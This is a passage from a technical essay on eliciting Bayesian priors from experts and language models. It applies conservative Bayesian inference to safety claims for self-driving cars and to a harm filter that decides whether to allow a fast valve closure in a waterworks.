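Checking judgments about rare events also takes many cases. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 unrelated accidents a probability of 0.001, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no accidents was 90 per cent if the expert was right, but it was still 37 per cent if the true probabilities were ten times higher.

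People also have little intuition for very small probabilities. Few engineers could say with confidence whether an accident had a chance of one in ten thousand or one in a million. Those estimates differ by 6.6 bits, and a change of one bit was enough to reverse the verdict on the fast closure.

Priors are also hard to elicit when theories are written as programs. Mikkola and colleagues distinguish quantities that mean something outside a model, such as the weight of a star, from those that have meaning only within it. An engineer can think about a burst rate but has no opinion about a particular 300-bit program. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows how to design accurate, efficient and general methods for eliciting priors for arbitrary models. They add that elicitation is uncommon partly because it lacks convenient software and convincing success stories, though they base some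 of this assessment on their own experience.

### Language models as experts

A language model is trained on a wide range of text, and it can answer thousands of questions in the time an engineer takes to answer a few. Selby and colleagues asked several models questions similar to ones another team had asked six psychology researchers about typical results in their fields. For effect sizes, most models gave priors centred on small values of 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4's were centred on about 0.5. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the researchers'. Telling a model to play an expert in a different subfield made no noticeable difference.

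The strength of the priors also varied between models. In a set of 25 invented tasks, the small model Mistral 7B occasionally gave priors that carried as much weight as a thousand or more imaginary trials. When Selby and colleagues asked for typical December weather in 25 cities, a simple statistical model often did better than the language model's prior after only two observations, the minimum it needed.

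Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) found clearer benefits in *AutoElicit*, which put each question to a model in 100 different wordings and mixed the answers into one prior. They used this prior to predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. The data covered 78 people and 371 labelled days, and were private, so the model could not have memorised them. With the elicited prior, the predictor reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior. On a heart disease task, GPT-3.5's prior gave no advantage, because the model mostly returned the uninformative prior.

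Capstick and colleagues also compared the priors GPT-3.5 gave when asked with the ones it seemed to use when it made predictions directly. The two differed on every real task in the comparison. A designer who asks a language model for its prior and then lets the same model judge actions cannot assume that the judgments follow from that prior.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six language models for priors on 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in print, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The priors were about as informative as five samples from the real data. When combined with the same samples, the prior from one model, o4-mini, gave a better estimate than a flat prior in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the subject and the number of samples.

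A harm filter needs both the estimate and its uncertainty to be right, but language models are poor at quantifying uncertainty. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95 per cent intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but letting models reason for longer did not consistently help.

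Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which widens new intervals according to how far earlier ones missed. The method requires similar questions with known answers, which nobody has for actions that have never been tried. It therefore helps least in the cases where a harm filter relies most on its prior.

### Wording, names and shared mistakes

The wording of a request can decide how strong the prior is. In *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model set priors for a coin's chance of heads after reading different descriptions of what someone believed. We can compare what each prior predicts after eight heads in ten tosses:

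| Belief described in the prompt | Model's prior | Chance of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| No particular view | Beta(1, 1) | 0.75 |
| Fair coin, quite confident | Beta(5, 5) | 0.65 |
| Strong bias towards heads | Beta(18, 2) | 0.87 |

The two numbers in each prior act as counts of imaginary heads and tails. The model did what the prompts implied, but it turned a phrase such as "quite confident" into ten imaginary tosses, and the writer may have meant two or fifty.

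Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors from language models on 18 outside prediction problems, chosen by a fixed rule to avoid picking favourable ones. With 20 data points per problem, the model's prior gave 1.7 to 7.4 per cent less error than the best standard prior on six problems, 8.8 to 57 per cent more on four, and about the same on the other eight. Most of their results come from one small model, so larger ones may do better.

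Most of the knowledge in the priors came from the variables' names. When Zou and Liu hid the names, the models returned guesses at or near zero. When they kept the names but shuffled the one-line descriptions, the prior barely changed on 17 of 28 problems. Where the names meant nothing, such as X1 to X8 in data about buildings, the model followed the wrong descriptions, and the error was up to 53 per cent higher than with a weak prior. A filter whose prior came from a language model might therefore avoid the problem of the missing word in language 2 but depend instead on whether someone had labelled the valve record "closure time" or "X4".

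Asking many times does not help much, because the answers share their mistakes. Errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated requests, rewordings and models from different companies, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one. An analyst who treats 20 answers as independent gets an interval about four and a half times narrower (the square root of 20), but its centre is just as wrong. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) has a model propose several sets of priors, each with a confidence score. This approach has a similar problem, because the sets may all leave out the same hazard even though they look like a class of priors.

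Zou and Liu had more success with a mixture of the model's prior and a weak one, weighted according to the data. This kept the extra error within 7.5 per cent in all 40 outside tests. For an untried closure, though, the data may favour neither prior.

In a test similar to the waterworks case, they asked a language model which factors determine the pressure drop in a pipe, without giving it the formula. On this and two similar problems, the model got the direction of every real influence right and assigned an effect of exactly zero to every irrelevant factor, but its estimates of the size of the real influences were inaccurate. This suggests that a designer might do better to ask a language model which hazards to consider than how much weight to give them.

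### The worst prior that fits one statement

Researchers including Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini developed conservative Bayesian inference to assess safety-critical software in systems such as nuclear plant protection, where an assessor may see no failures at all. The assessor makes only one or two statements, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below this value", rather than specify a full prior. The method then finds the prior that agrees with these statements but gives the least support to the safety claim. It is a form of robust Bayesian analysis in which the statements define the class of priors.

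*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 × 10^−8 fatal events per mile in 2013. A company aims to make its cars 100 times safer, at 1.09 × 10^−10, and is 90 per cent sure before road testing that it has succeeded. How many miles without a fatality does it need before it can be 95 per cent sure that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers?

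The company's goal is g, the human rate is b and the company's starting confidence is t. The statement fixes how much weight lies at or below g, but not how that weight is distributed. The worst prior puts all of it at g. A clean record is slightly less likely at g than at any lower rate, so it gives the claim less support.

The remaining weight, 1 − t, lies above g. Any of it between g and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above b. It goes only just above, because higher rates would make a clean record less likely and the miles would soon count against them. The worst prior therefore has just two points, and after n clean miles Bayes' rule gives

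odds that the claim is true = [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − g) / (1 − b)]^n

For rates this small, the last factor is very nearly e^(n × (b − g)). The company starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, so

n ≈ ln(19/9) / (b − g) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10^−8) ≈ 69 million miles

A classical test that uses no prior needs 275 million miles. The result depends heavily on the company's starting confidence:

| Confidence that the goal is met | Clean miles needed |
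|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

Zhao and colleagues report the first and last figures, and the formula gives the middle one. The method takes the company's statement at face value and is conservative about everything else. If the company's confidence should have been 60 per cent, the formula gives 76 per cent confidence after 69 million clean miles, instead of 95. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the statement on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. They accept that nobody has worked out how to justify beliefs as strong as self-driving cars would need.

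No amount of driving without a fatality can support a claim stricter than the goal g, because the worst prior puts no weight below g. The company in the example also assumes that no car can have a fatality rate below 10^−15, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. After one fatality, the worst prior moves the 90 per cent down from g to this floor, where a fatality would be almost impossible. To be 95 per cent sure of a rate below 4.12 × 10^−9, the company would then need 3.88 billion miles, compared with 948 million under a Jeffreys prior. Lowering the floor by a factor of ten would add about 560 million miles, although the floor had no effect before the fatality.

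The calculation assumes a constant failure rate and treats each mile as independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) relaxes the independence assumption by adding another unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure.

### One statement for a harm filter

The total-mass rule blocks an action if the share of posterior weight on risks above C exceeds gamma. Conservative Bayesian inference gives the largest value this share can take, given the engineers' statement. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that fast closures burst the main at a rate of 0.001 or less, and both C and gamma are 0.05. Before any trial, up to 10 per cent of the weight may lie above C, so the rule blocks the closure. After 15 closures without a burst, this maximum falls to just under 5 per cent, and the rule allows the next closure.

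The builders of languages 1 and 2 would get the same answer, because the engineers' statement is about the burst rate, not the length of any theory. This is a considerable advantage over a simplicity prior when people understand the harm well enough to discuss it.

But somebody has to carry out the 15 closures, and if the true burst rate is 0.05 per closure, the chance of at least one burst is 54 per cent. Without trials, the method just returns the engineers' own doubt of 10 per cent. If they had said they were 96 per cent sure, the filter would have allowed the first closure based only on their judgement.

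Designers also cannot ask for a separate statement about each of the thousands of actions a filter checks, so they have to group them. If they choose "valve movements", a thousand harmless slow movements count as a thousand trials, and the filter treats the first fast closure as almost certainly safe and allows it. If they choose "fast closures", there are no trials to count. Both groups describe the record correctly, and the designers cannot tell from the statistics that speed is what matters.

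The method also cannot supply a theory that nobody has considered. The engineers' 90 per cent is supposed to allow for every way the main could burst, including ways they cannot name, but an engineer who has never heard of water hammer may sincerely say 99 per cent. The worst prior can then place only 1 per cent on dangerous rates. The engineer's estimate covers only the harm the analyst asked about. A pressure surge can briefly lower the pressure in a pipe enough to draw dirty water in through its leaks. If the analyst asked only about bursts, the filter could allow a closure that contaminated the town's water without bursting a pipe.
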